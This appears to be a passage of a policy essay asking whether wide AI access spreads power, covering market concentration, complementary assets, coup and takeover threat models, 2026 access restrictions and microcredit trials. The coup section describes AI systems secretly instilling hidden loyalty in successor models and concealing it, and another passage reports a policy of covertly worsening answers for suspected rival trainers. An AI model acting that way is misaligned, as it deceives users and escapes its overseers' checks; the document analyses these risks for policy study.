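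Models look competitive in data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many competing models, and concentration is far higher among the suppliers of physical equipment. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July. However, the OpenRouter data probably understate concentration among models because they exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

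Other estimates of concentration in the model market are higher. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. It classes the market as moderately concentrated in 2026 because it uses an older threshold of 2,500. Under the current threshold, the market is still highly concentrated. The four largest providers held about 81 percent, down from 95.

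Spending by large companies seems even more concentrated. In a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, 100 executives expected OpenAI to receive 53 percent of their spending on models in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 percent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,457. A survey by another investment firm, Menlo Ventures, put Anthropic ahead in mid-2025, with 32 percent of business use to OpenAI's 25, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Such figures are hard to compare. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that Menlo's figures and those of Ramp, which tracks company card spending, cover different firms and measure different things.

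Open models have also earned much less revenue than their quality and price would suggest. Brookings cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech that found closed models had about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. The OpenRouter figures suggest that open models have since gained users, at least among developers who compare several models, but don't show a matching gain in revenue.

The trend in concentration also depends on the measure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts relationships between organisations instead of sales, and finds that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026 even as more organisations joined the industry. In compute and hardware, the best-connected tenth of 740 organisations accounted for about 86 percent of the relationships. So the leading model developer has lost market share while the industry's largest companies have become more central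 to it.

### The same tool with unequal assets

Teece's reasoning also applies to the firms that use AI. Suppose a small firm has 1 unit of other assets and a large firm has 100, and both use the same AI tool, whose quality rises from 1 to 10. The result depends on how the tool and the assets combine.

A company's output may be limited by whichever is scarcer, the capability of its AI tools or the assets it uses them with. Suppose one delivery company has 1 van, another has 100, and both use the same software, which can at first schedule only one van. Each company runs one van, and they split the market equally. When the software can schedule ten, the large company runs ten vans and the small company still runs one, so the small company's share falls from 50 to 9 percent.

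The tool may instead multiply what the assets produce, for example by letting each van make ten times as many deliveries. Both companies then grow tenfold, and the small one's share stays near 1 percent.

Finally, the tool may do the same work as the assets. Suppose two translation agencies, one with 1 translator and the other with 100, each use an AI system that first does the work of one translator and later the work of ten. Measured in translators' work, the small agency's output rises from 2 to 11 and the large one's from 101 to 110, so the small agency's share of their combined output rises from 2 to 9 percent.

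| Output equals | Small firm's output | Large firm's output | Small firm's share | Its share if the tool reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller of tool and assets | 1 → 1 | 1 → 10 | 50% → 9% | 1% |
| Tool times assets | 1 → 10 | 100 → 1,000 | 1% → 1% | 1% |
| Tool plus assets | 2 → 11 | 101 → 110 | 2% → 9% | 48% |

Both firms have equal access in every row, so the differences come from whether AI needs the other assets or replaces them. This is the main point on which supporters and critics of the access argument disagree, and it matters more as AI improves. If the tool reaches 1,000, the small firm has almost half the market when AI replaces the assets, and about 1 percent when it needs them.

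Most businesses can save on some costs with AI but not others, like the founder in the earlier example, who saved on legal work and software but not on premises and stock. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) argues that generative AI is often easy to adopt, but that developing new applications with it takes substantial organisational and managerial capacity. A small firm may therefore catch up with larger ones in routine writing but fall behind them in new products.

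Some assets may become more valuable because AI makes the work around them cheaper. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) describes "accountability assets", which make AI's output usable when someone has to defend a decision. For instance, a two-person firm could use AI to prepare a company's accounts, but a bank might still want an established auditor's signature.

### Which firms use AI

Larger firms have been quicker to buy AI for their whole organisation. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or under contract to it, compared US public companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with companies that had not (*How Organizations Use AI*, 2026). The median buyer had revenue of $2,275 million and 2,934 employees, while the median non-buyer had $210 million and 424 employees. Within the same industry, companies in the top 5 percent by revenue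 were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have bought it.

The buyers also tended to have more of the assets in Teece's theory. Chatterji and colleagues added up each company's past spending on sales, management and administration as a measure of its organisational capabilities. Companies with a higher total per employee in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to adopt the product later. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the link was half as strong and could have been due to chance.

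These results show which companies bought one product, but they are weak evidence of who gained from it. Companies that didn't buy it may use a competitor's AI, and the study leaves out private firms, which include nearly all small businesses. Among the buyers, larger companies also used the product less per employee.

Deep use of AI is still limited even among the largest companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which relies on companies' annual legal filings, found that 11 percent of the 500 large US companies in the index had built AI deeply into their business processes in 2025. Two-thirds of these deep adopters were technology companies. Adoption was higher in companies with more employees within the technology sector, but not in other sectors. The deep adopters were not measurably more productive than the rest.

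Larger firms adopt AI sooner, and some evidence suggests they also gain more from it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises research from 2024 that linked investment in AI to higher sales, employment and product innovation, with the growth concentrated among larger firms. This is consistent with firms needing other assets to benefit from AI, but another possible explanation is that growing firms have more money to invest in it.

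The best evidence that AI replaces assets comes from new businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compared small areas within the same city before and after ChatGPT's release. Areas with more AI activity gained about eight more small firms per quarter relative to the others, while fewer large firms started there. Its explanation is that generative AI lowers the fixed costs of starting a business and does some of the work of scarce managers, so founders can begin with a smaller organisation. This supports the promise of easier entry, but the count of new firms does not measure their sales or survival, so small firms' market share could have stayed the same even as their number grew.

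## The case that power lies with whoever holds the strongest systems

The argument about complementary assets assumes that everyone can use roughly the same AI. Other critics doubt this, because developers use new models before the public does and governments can obtain versions that ordinary customers cannot. If whoever has the strongest system wins a conflict, wide access to weaker ones may do little to disperse power.

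*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which a small group or one person uses AI to seize control of a country. The researchers accept part of Zuckerberg's reasoning. They write that if everyone had the same capabilities in hacking, weapons research and political strategy, people could keep each other in check and a small group would struggle to take over. But they expect a few people to have much stronger capabilities than everyone else.

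### The gap between internal and public models

Developers run new models internally for months before releasing them, according to Forethought. That delay matters more the faster AI improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that larger training runs, better algorithms and refinements after training are together equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 30 every year. At that rate, a six-month delay is equivalent to a factor of about 5.5 in training compute. If progress were ten times as fast, the same six months would equal five years of progress at the 2025 rate. That is longer than the roughly four years between GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and GPT-4. Zuckerberg, writing for Meta, considers even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable".

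Releasing a model also leaves some people able to run far more copies of it than others. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matches human experts, if each copy is as efficient as a human brain. An executive with a million agents would have much more power than a citizen with one, even if both used the same model.

Many employees of AI companies can use the newest models, so a chief executive would struggle to keep a dangerous capability secret. This could change if AI replaces the researchers and only a few senior people still need access. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required developers to tell the public what their internal models could do. A small group could therefore have much better AI than outsiders realised.

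Competition between developers reduces this danger but does not remove it. Goldstein and Salib expect rivals to stay within months of the leader, while Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink. Forethought also argues that executives or officials could misuse their position even if several companies had similar models.

### How a small lead can grow

AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. A developer with a better model would make its next model sooner, and that model would speed up the research again.

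MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple formula to show how a fixed lead in time can become a growing lead in capability. Their formula is for rival economies, but it also works for rival developers. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with the leader always one year ahead. If capability grows at a steady exponential rate, it equals e^t after t years, where e is about 2.7. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then e^(t+1) / e^t, which is always about 2.7. If growth accelerates so that capability equals e^(t²), the ratio becomes e^(2t+1), which rises every year.

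| Years from now | Leader's advantage with steady growth | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times |

With accelerating growth, the follower still reaches every level one year after the leader, but the leader's advantage grows because each year brings more progress. The formula assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. But rivals copy published methods and train their models on the output of released ones, which can shorten the delay. Copying is harder when the leader keeps its best model and methods to itself.

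In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg concedes the same point about self-improving AI with a numerical example. He imagines a system that finds ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. It would need only about 1 percent of the world's compute to match everyone else combined. With 5 percent, it would have 500 units of effective compute against everyone else's 95, or 84 percent of the total.

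Zuckerberg answers that Meta and like-minded companies should build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement, while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But in this example, people direct 95 percent of the compute and only 16 percent of the effective compute. The plan therefore works only if companies quickly pass their efficiency gains on to the public, or if several developers reach self-improvement at about the same time. Zuckerberg discusses the second possibility, but he doubts that people can rely on such systems to be benevolent. He also says the "most dangerous scenario" is that leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves. His critics agree about that danger but disagree with him about whether wide release can prevent it.

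### When rulers and employers no longer need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Robots that obeyed one commander would remove this obstacle. They would not have to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

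The commander might have built this obedience in openly, perhaps on the grounds that a head of state is entitled to command the armed forces. Forethought also describes a secret route, in which an executive tells the AI systems that develop the company's next model to make it loyal to him and to hide the fact. That model does the same to its successor, and eventually the armed forces buy a system with the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought thought it would be hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed because it took so much human technical work, but AI could later do that work.

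Workers could lose their bargaining power even without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. The employer would then have little reason to pay a person more than $10,000 for the same work, and a strike would lose most of its force, even if every employee had a free chatbot.

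Drago and Laine extend the argument to governments. They think states build schools and roads largely because productive citizens pay taxes, and because citizens can threaten a government's hold on power. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would need its people less, as happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

Oil states have turned out very differently, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were both poor in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, is a prosperous democracy. So income that does not depend on citizens' work need not lead to neglect. Eibl and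 Hertog think rulers' welfare policies reflect the threats to their rule. If AI could also put down a revolt, rulers would lose that reason to look after people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that power could become concentrated without anyone seeking it. About 60 percent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People therefore shape the economy by working and buying, as well as by voting. If firms replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, people lose wages and then influence as customers. They then lose political influence too, because the companies that gain can spend more on lobbying. The paper distinguishes "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet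 basic needs. In the relative case, average living standards could rise throughout.

These arguments depend on AI becoming able to replace nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If AI still needs people for some essential tasks, those people could refuse to do them.

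Specialists nevertheless take the danger seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, who rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. On average, they put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years at more than 10 percent, even with practical countermeasures. However, the survey's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as the collapse of democracy worldwide, so the estimate is weak evidence about the chance of a coup in particular.

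### How developers divided access in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how the strongest models reach some users before others. In April the company gave its Mythos model to selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, so they could protect their software against AI attacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reported that about 150 organisations received this early version. The public waited about two months for Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards. Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to the technology site VKTR.

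The newest versions, from November, follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, but an organisation that wants Mythos for security or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The barrier is permission, so an allowance like Frazier's "token floor" would not remove it. At the end of November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that approved government security teams could use Mythos too.

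There is a good safety case for this order. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to repair the flaws. A model that helps design medicines could also help someone design a pathogen, which can't be fixed with a patch the way a software flaw can. Forethought is concerned about exclusive access, but it also wants the people who secure critical systems to get hacking capabilities first. It says several parties should monitor them so that nobody secretly exploits a flaw instead of repairing it.

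A government can also decide who gets access. In mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, according to a company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first, and the public regained Fable at the end of June. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

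Bove reports that earlier in the year the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A developer with a strong model can therefore act as a check on the state, but the state can weaken that check if it is able to switch off the developer's products.

### The objection that restriction concentrates power

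Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks safety is now used to justify the concentration of power it should guard against. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work with the best models and on what, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, he writes, but can hardly use the systems that grew out of them.

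Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy under which a model's answers could be secretly worsened when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects more to the company's assumption that the decision "was theirs to make" than to the policy itself.

Fable 5 had two kinds of restriction. It limited help with pathogens, which protects the public. VKTR reports that it also redirected some requests for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Limits on training rival models also protect the developer's market position. Zuckerberg defends distillation in his essay for Meta and warns that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation. Meta would benefit commercially from learning from rivals' models, but his warning could still be right.

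Konwinski also argues that restriction makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many capable people could find and correct mistakes, and he wants the same for AI. He proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He compares this to the open protocols of the early internet, which anyone could build on.

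One weakness in the comparison with the internet is that anyone could adopt a protocol cheaply, while Konwinski himself puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He concedes that a commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. Its contributors could find errors that those companies miss and develop methods they overlook, but they probably could not counter a developer that kept a much stronger model to itself.

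The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both want access to AI to be spread widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI, and Forethought opposes a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary. Drago and Laine want to put AI in the hands of ordinary people. They also want better defences against AI-enabled attacks, partly because fear of such attacks drives the calls for central control.

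### Strong AI for the institutions that check power

These objections still leave a narrower case for giving access to courts, legislatures, auditors and rival firms, which may need AI close to the strongest to check the people who control the strongest systems. An auditor with a weak model could miss a stronger model's hidden loyalty. A legislature could struggle to judge a military contract if only the executive could analyse the software.

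Forethought recommends different degrees of sharing for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing development and use |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people securing critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
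| Political and strategic advice | Usually the public; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Sharing a dangerous capability with a few trusted bodies is meant to avoid the worst case, in which one actor alone holds it. This creates some risk of theft or misuse, but far less than giving it to everyone. The bodies also have to be independent of each other. If a president controlled both the agency using a system and the agency inspecting it, the inspections would add little protection.

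By this standard, access in 2026 is lopsided. The organisations that received Mythos early were mainly companies and federal agencies, which used it largely to protect computer systems. Federal testing before release gives the government a check on Anthropic, but it also gives the executive branch early access to the strongest models. Congress and the courts would need comparable access to check the executive.

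Rival firms can provide a different kind of check. Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's AI could not spread through every weapon. Developers could also use their models to monitor each other's systems, but only while those models are about equally capable. Governments therefore have a reason to care about competition at the frontier even when customers are happy with cheaper models.

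Forethought argues that auditors looking for a hidden loyalty in a model should be able to examine its internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. An ordinary account gives a customer none of these, however powerful the model.

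## What the microcredit trials found

Supporters and critics of broad AI access disagree about how much people with few other assets can do with a resource that better-off people already have. Economists have tested this with small loans. In January 2015 the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published six randomised trials of microcredit. The trials covered more than 37,000 people, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Microcredit does not live up to promise of transforming lives* (2015), and measured results one to four years after the loans became available.

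### Six trials in six countries

In most of the trials, a lender opened branches in some communities and not in others. The Bosnian lender instead held a lottery among individual applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. The loan terms in the table come from Meager's *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019). Most of the take-up figures come from *Microcredit*, an evidence review by J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. J-PAL reports take-up as ranges for groups of trials.

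| Country | Who could borrow | Lottery among | Liability | Yearly interest | Length | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Applicants just below the lender's standard | Individuals | Individual | 22% | 14 months | 40% or more |
| Ethiopia | Rural households | Communities | Group | 12% | 36 months | 13–31% |
| India | Women in poor city neighbourhoods | Communities | Group | 24% | 40 months | 18% |
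| Mexico | Women with a business or hoping to start one | Communities | Group | 100% | 16 months | 13–31% |
| Mongolia | Rural women who had registered interest | Communities | Group or individual | 24% | 19 months | 40% or more |
| Morocco | Rural households | Communities | Group | 13.5% | 24 months | 13–31% |

The Mexican trial was the largest, with over 16,000 households, and its lender charged about eight times the interest rate of the lender in the Ethiopian trial. Under group liability, borrowers must cover the debt of any group member who fails to repay.

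When lenders offered microcredit to the general population, at least two-thirds of people turned it down. Lenders had expected much higher take-up, since most people in these communities already borrowed from relatives, shopkeepers or moneylenders, and microcredit was meant to be a cheaper and more regular source. Low take-up also made the effects harder to measure. In Mexico and Morocco, the offer raised borrowing from the lender by only about 10 percentage points.

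### The Hyderabad trial

The Indian trial is the oldest of the six and followed households for longest. *The Miracle of Microfinance?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports on this trial, which was run with Spandana, a for-profit lender that had grown from 520 borrowers in 1998 to 1.2 million in 2008. Spandana lent to groups of six to ten women. A first loan was 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time, repaid over 50 weeks. Groups that repaid could then borrow up to 20,000 rupees per member. Spandana did not require anyone to start a business and offered no training, so the trial tested credit alone.

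Spandana chose 120 poor neighbourhoods of Hyderabad where it was willing either to open a branch or to stay out. The researchers dropped 16 of them because many migrant workers lived there. They sorted the other 104 into pairs with similar spending and debt, and picked one from each pair by lottery. Spandana began operating in those 52 neighbourhoods between April 2006 and April 2007.

The households were poor, but 68 percent already had a loan before the trial, usually from an informal source. The average debt was 38,000 rupees, almost four times Spandana's first loan.

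The first survey reached 6,863 households, generally 15 to 18 months after lending began. Spandana had expected 80 percent of eligible households to become customers. Only 18 percent did, compared with 5 percent in the other neighbourhoods, where some women had joined Spandana groups elsewhere. Rival lenders had also moved into both sets of neighbourhoods, so 26.7 percent of households in the Spandana neighbourhoods had a microloan from any lender, compared with 18.3 percent in the others, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. Nobody could keep rival lenders out of the other neighbourhoods, so the trial compares easier access to microcredit with harder access.

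Households in the Spandana neighbourhoods spent more on business equipment than those in the comparison neighbourhoods. They had also opened more businesses in the past year (6.8 per 100 households, against 5.3), and women owned almost all of the extra ones. But the share of households with a business did not rise significantly. Averaged over all households, profit was 354 rupees a month higher, a difference that chance could explain. Even if real, the difference was small for a household that spent about 6,500 rupees a month.

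This average combines very different results for old and new businesses. Among existing businesses, average monthly profit roughly doubled, from 2,038 to 4,143 rupees. Profits in the two sets of neighbourhoods hardly differed except in the top 5 percent, where they exceeded 15,050 rupees a month. Banerjee and colleagues point out that neither microcredit's supporters nor its sceptics expected it to work best for businesses that were already profitable.

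New businesses did worse in the Spandana neighbourhoods. The median one earned 1,250 rupees a month less than the median new business elsewhere, and new businesses had an average of 0.11 employees, compared with 0.29 elsewhere. More of them sold food, which takes little more than pots and pans, and fewer involved driving a rickshaw or other vehicle. The most likely explanation is that easier credit led people with weaker prospects to start businesses when they otherwise would not have.

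Total consumption did not change significantly, but households spent differently. They bought 17 percent more durable goods, such as refrigerators and motorcycles. They spent about a tenth less on what local people called temptations, including tobacco, alcohol and gambling, and a fifth less on festivals. The household head and spouse together worked about three more hours a week, mostly in their own business. A loan helped some families make a large purchase by working more and giving up small pleasures. The researchers found no effect on health, education or women's influence.

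Spandana began lending in the comparison neighbourhoods in May 2008. By the second survey, in 2009 and 2010, about a third of households in both groups had a microloan. Those in the original neighbourhoods had borrowed for longer and in larger amounts, and had about 25 percent more business assets. Their profits were higher only above the 85th percentile, and average consumption still did not differ between the groups.

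The trial shows that the offer did little for the average household over 18 months, but it cannot rule out a large effect on the people who borrowed because of it. At the first survey, consumption per person was 10 rupees a month higher in the Spandana neighbourhoods. Dividing that by the 8.4-percentage-point difference in borrowing gives a gain of 122 rupees, or 9 percent, for each new borrower. But the 90 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of 43 percent to a rise of 60 percent.

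### What the six trials show together

In their introduction to the volume, Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman noted a "lack of evidence of transformative effects on the average borrower" (quoted in Center for Global Development, *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty*, 2015). None of the six trials found a significant rise in total household income. Consumption rose in Mongolia and fell in Bosnia, and food security worsened in Ethiopia.

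All six trials found some growth in business activity. Borrowers invested more, and in several countries they sold more, but J-PAL reports that average profits rose significantly only in Morocco, by 22 percent, and larger businesses drove that increase. Moroccan household income stayed about the same because borrowers cut back on wage labour as profits rose. They depended less on an employer as a result, which changed their bargaining position in a way that income figures don't measure.

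The trials' closest direct measure of power was influence within the household. Four trials measured whether women had more say in decisions, and three found no change. In Mexico, where the lender promoted empowerment as part of its product, women gained slightly more say. Overall, the trials give little support to the idea, central to the microcredit movement, that a woman with her own loan would become more powerful at home.

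There are also good reasons not to conclude that microcredit fails. Many of the people whose borrowing the trials changed were marginal customers for the lenders. Bosnian borrowers had fallen just short of the lender's usual standard, and Spandana left its preferred neighbourhoods out of the lottery. Keener or better-qualified customers may gain more from a loan, but most of these trials could not measure their gains.

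Some of the statistically insignificant results are also compatible with large benefits. According to the Center for Global Development, the best estimate for Bosnia was that profits rose by more than $700 a year, adjusted for local prices. A poor family might well find that transformative, but the trial was too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. The estimate for Mongolia was close to zero.

The trials also found no widespread harm of the kind critics feared, according to J-PAL. In 2010, after reports of suicides among people in debt, an official in Andhra Pradesh, whose capital was Hyderabad, had accused lenders of making "hyperprofits off the poor". The trials' averages over thousands of households could miss a small number of ruined borrowers, but they make it unlikely that debt impoverished most customers.

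Finally, borrowers gained more freedom over when to earn and spend. Mexican women with access to loans were better able to avoid selling possessions to pay off debts. The Center for Global Development cites David Roodman, who wrote a book on microfinance and argues that if development means having more choices, then microcredit is successful development. This is a fair defence of the loans as a service, but the extra choices shift power only if they improve a borrower's position against someone else.

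Esther Duflo, who worked on the Indian and Moroccan trials, concluded in a statement by Innovations for Poverty Action that the loans helped, but not enough to justify charitable donations to the standard microcredit model. She thought investors could fund the loans instead, since lenders could make a profit from them.

### Pooling the results

Counting how many trials found a significant effect is a poor way to combine them. Suppose ten trials each estimate a gain of 10, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 8. None of the estimates is significant, because an estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. If the ten trials measure the same effect, pooling them cuts the standard error to 8/√10, or about 2.5. The gain of 10 is then about four times its standard error, which makes it significant.

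However, a loan at 12 percent in rural Ethiopia and one at 100 percent in Mexico probably don't have the same effect. It would be just as extreme to assume that the trials have nothing in common. Meager used a method between the two, called a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats the true effects in different places as related but not identical, and estimates both their average and how much they really vary. It then moves each trial's result towards the average, and moves imprecise results further. If the average and the spread of the true effects were known, the calculation would be:

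weight on a trial's own result = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Suppose the average effect is 4 and the spread is 3, and two trials both report a gain of 20. The first has a standard error of 1.5, so its result gets a weight of 9/11.25, or 0.8, and the revised estimate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 = 16.8. The second has a standard error of 6, so its high figure is more likely to be due to luck. Its result gets a weight of only 0.2, and the revised estimate is 7.2.

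Meager applied the method to the six trials and an earlier one in the Philippines. The average effects on business results and household spending were typically about 5 percent of the comparison group's level, and they could be zero. Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman had guessed from "eyeballing" the results that pooling them would reveal significant increases in business size and profits, but Meager's analysis did not confirm this. J-PAL notes that researchers still disagree about whether the pooled effect on profits is detectable.

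About 60 percent of the variation between the trials' results was due to chance. The Center for Global Development had stressed how much the six countries differed and warned against applying results from one place to another. Meager's analysis suggests that the true effects were more alike than they looked. The remaining differences had more to do with features of the loans, such as interest rates, than with how researchers ran the trials, but seven trials are too few to settle that.

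Microcredit had precisely zero effect on profit for households without previous business experience. The average effect for households with experience was large but uncertain, and it varied more between countries.

An average effect, however precise, cannot show whether many households gained or only a few. In *Aggregating distributional treatment effects*, Meager (2022) therefore compared household outcomes such as profit at each percentile. Access to microcredit had a precisely estimated effect of about zero from the 5th to the 75th percentile. Above that, the effects were large but uncertain, particularly for households with business experience.

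Part of that zero arises because only about 35 percent of the comparison households in Hyderabad had a business at the first survey, and the rest had no profit to increase. But if microcredit had turned many households without a business into successful traders, as its founders hoped, profits would have risen at percentiles well below the 75th.

A comparison of percentiles also doesn't show which households gained. The top incomes were higher where people had access to credit, but the households that earned them might have been near the top anyway, or might have risen from the middle. To find out which, researchers need information about each household from before the loans arrived.

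### Hyderabad after six years

In October 2010 the government of Andhra Pradesh barred microlenders from making new loans or approaching borrowers for repayment. Nearly all of their borrowers in the state defaulted. The researchers went back in 2012 and surveyed 5,744 of the Hyderabad households, none of which still had access to microcredit. It had been available for about four years in the original neighbourhoods and about two in the others.

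*Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) separates households that had run a business before microcredit arrived from those that started one later or never did. About 30 percent of households were in the first group.

Existing owners with the longer access had about double the revenue of existing owners elsewhere, about 3,100 rupees more in business assets, and 28 percent higher monthly profit. The other households showed no significant change in assets, revenue or profit. The defaults explain little of these differences, because unpaid debt was only about 470 rupees larger per household in the neighbourhoods with longer access.

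It is unusual for the effect of a loan to grow after the lender has left. The researchers explain it by the cost of moving to a better way of working, such as from hand sewing to a machine. They estimate that the move had a fixed cost of about 7,900 rupees. It was worthwhile for an owner who could put in about 13,500 rupees of her own money, or 18,500 in total if she had to borrow at 25 percent interest. With a loan limit of 12,000 rupees, the effect of credit depends on what the owner already has:

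| Owner's own money | Most she can invest with credit | What credit changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 16,000 | Too little to make the move |
| 8,000 | 20,000 | She can make the move |
| 15,000 | 27,000 | She could already make it, and now expands |

The owner with 4,000 rupees is in a poverty trap. Her business earns too little for her to save up for the better method, and the loan is too small to make up the difference. The researchers estimate that a third of existing owners were in this position, while 37 percent could move up to the better method because of credit and 30 percent had already passed the threshold. The middle group, who were neither the poorest owners nor the richest, accounted for 73 percent of the growth in business capital.

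The exact thresholds are uncertain. The researchers had to infer most owners' starting wealth from how much they invested, and the confidence interval for the fixed cost runs from 100 to 14,400 rupees. But the survey supports one of the model's predictions, that owners who could move up would also borrow more from other sources. After six years, existing owners in the original neighbourhoods had about 12,000 rupees more in other business loans than their counterparts.

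The younger age of newcomers' businesses does not seem to fully explain why they did badly. Spandana opened its branches at different times over a year, which let the researchers compare businesses of the same age. Businesses that opened shortly before Spandana arrived scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an index of business results than similar businesses in the matched neighbourhoods, while those that opened after it arrived scored 0.18 lower. The second result could be due to chance, but the difference between the two is probably not. Differences in wealth do not seem to fully explain it either, though only 481 households had the data to test this.

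Running a business before cheap credit was available is therefore a sign that a person has something else that makes credit useful. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be ability, motivation, skills or the freedom to travel around the city. In the terms of the AI debate, these are complementary assets, which the loan did not supply.

### Wider gaps among the people credit reached

Microcredit reached mostly poor people, but some were better placed to use it than others. The six-year follow-up estimates can show what happened to the gap between existing business owners and everyone else. The figures are average monthly profits in rupees, counting households without a business as zero.

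| | Existing owners | Other households | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of access | 4,482 | 989 | 3,493 | 4.5 |
| Four years of access | 5,751 | 1,253 | 4,498 | 4.6 |
| Four years, if the others in fact gained nothing | 5,751 | 989 | 4,762 | 5.8 |

The gap in rupees grew by about 1,000, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The change in the ratio is less certain, because it depends on whether the other households' gain of 264 rupees was real. If it was, both groups gained by roughly the same percentage and their relative positions hardly changed. If it was due to chance, the owners' relative lead grew considerably. In neither case does access appear to have brought the two groups closer together.

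Profit is also only part of a household's income. At the second survey, comparison households averaged 953 rupees a month from their own businesses and 5,514 from wages, so the gap in total income grew by a much smaller percentage than the gap in profit. Average consumption had not risen significantly for either group after six years.

The Hyderabad surveys covered only poor neighbourhoods, so even the highest earners in them are far from the top of Indian society. A stallholder who starts to earn 15,000 rupees a month moves ahead of her neighbours, but she may also be catching up with the shopkeepers and wholesalers of richer districts. Access could therefore widen gaps among the poor while narrowing the gap between the most successful poor people and the rich. The trial has no data on the second gap, which matters more for the concentration of power.

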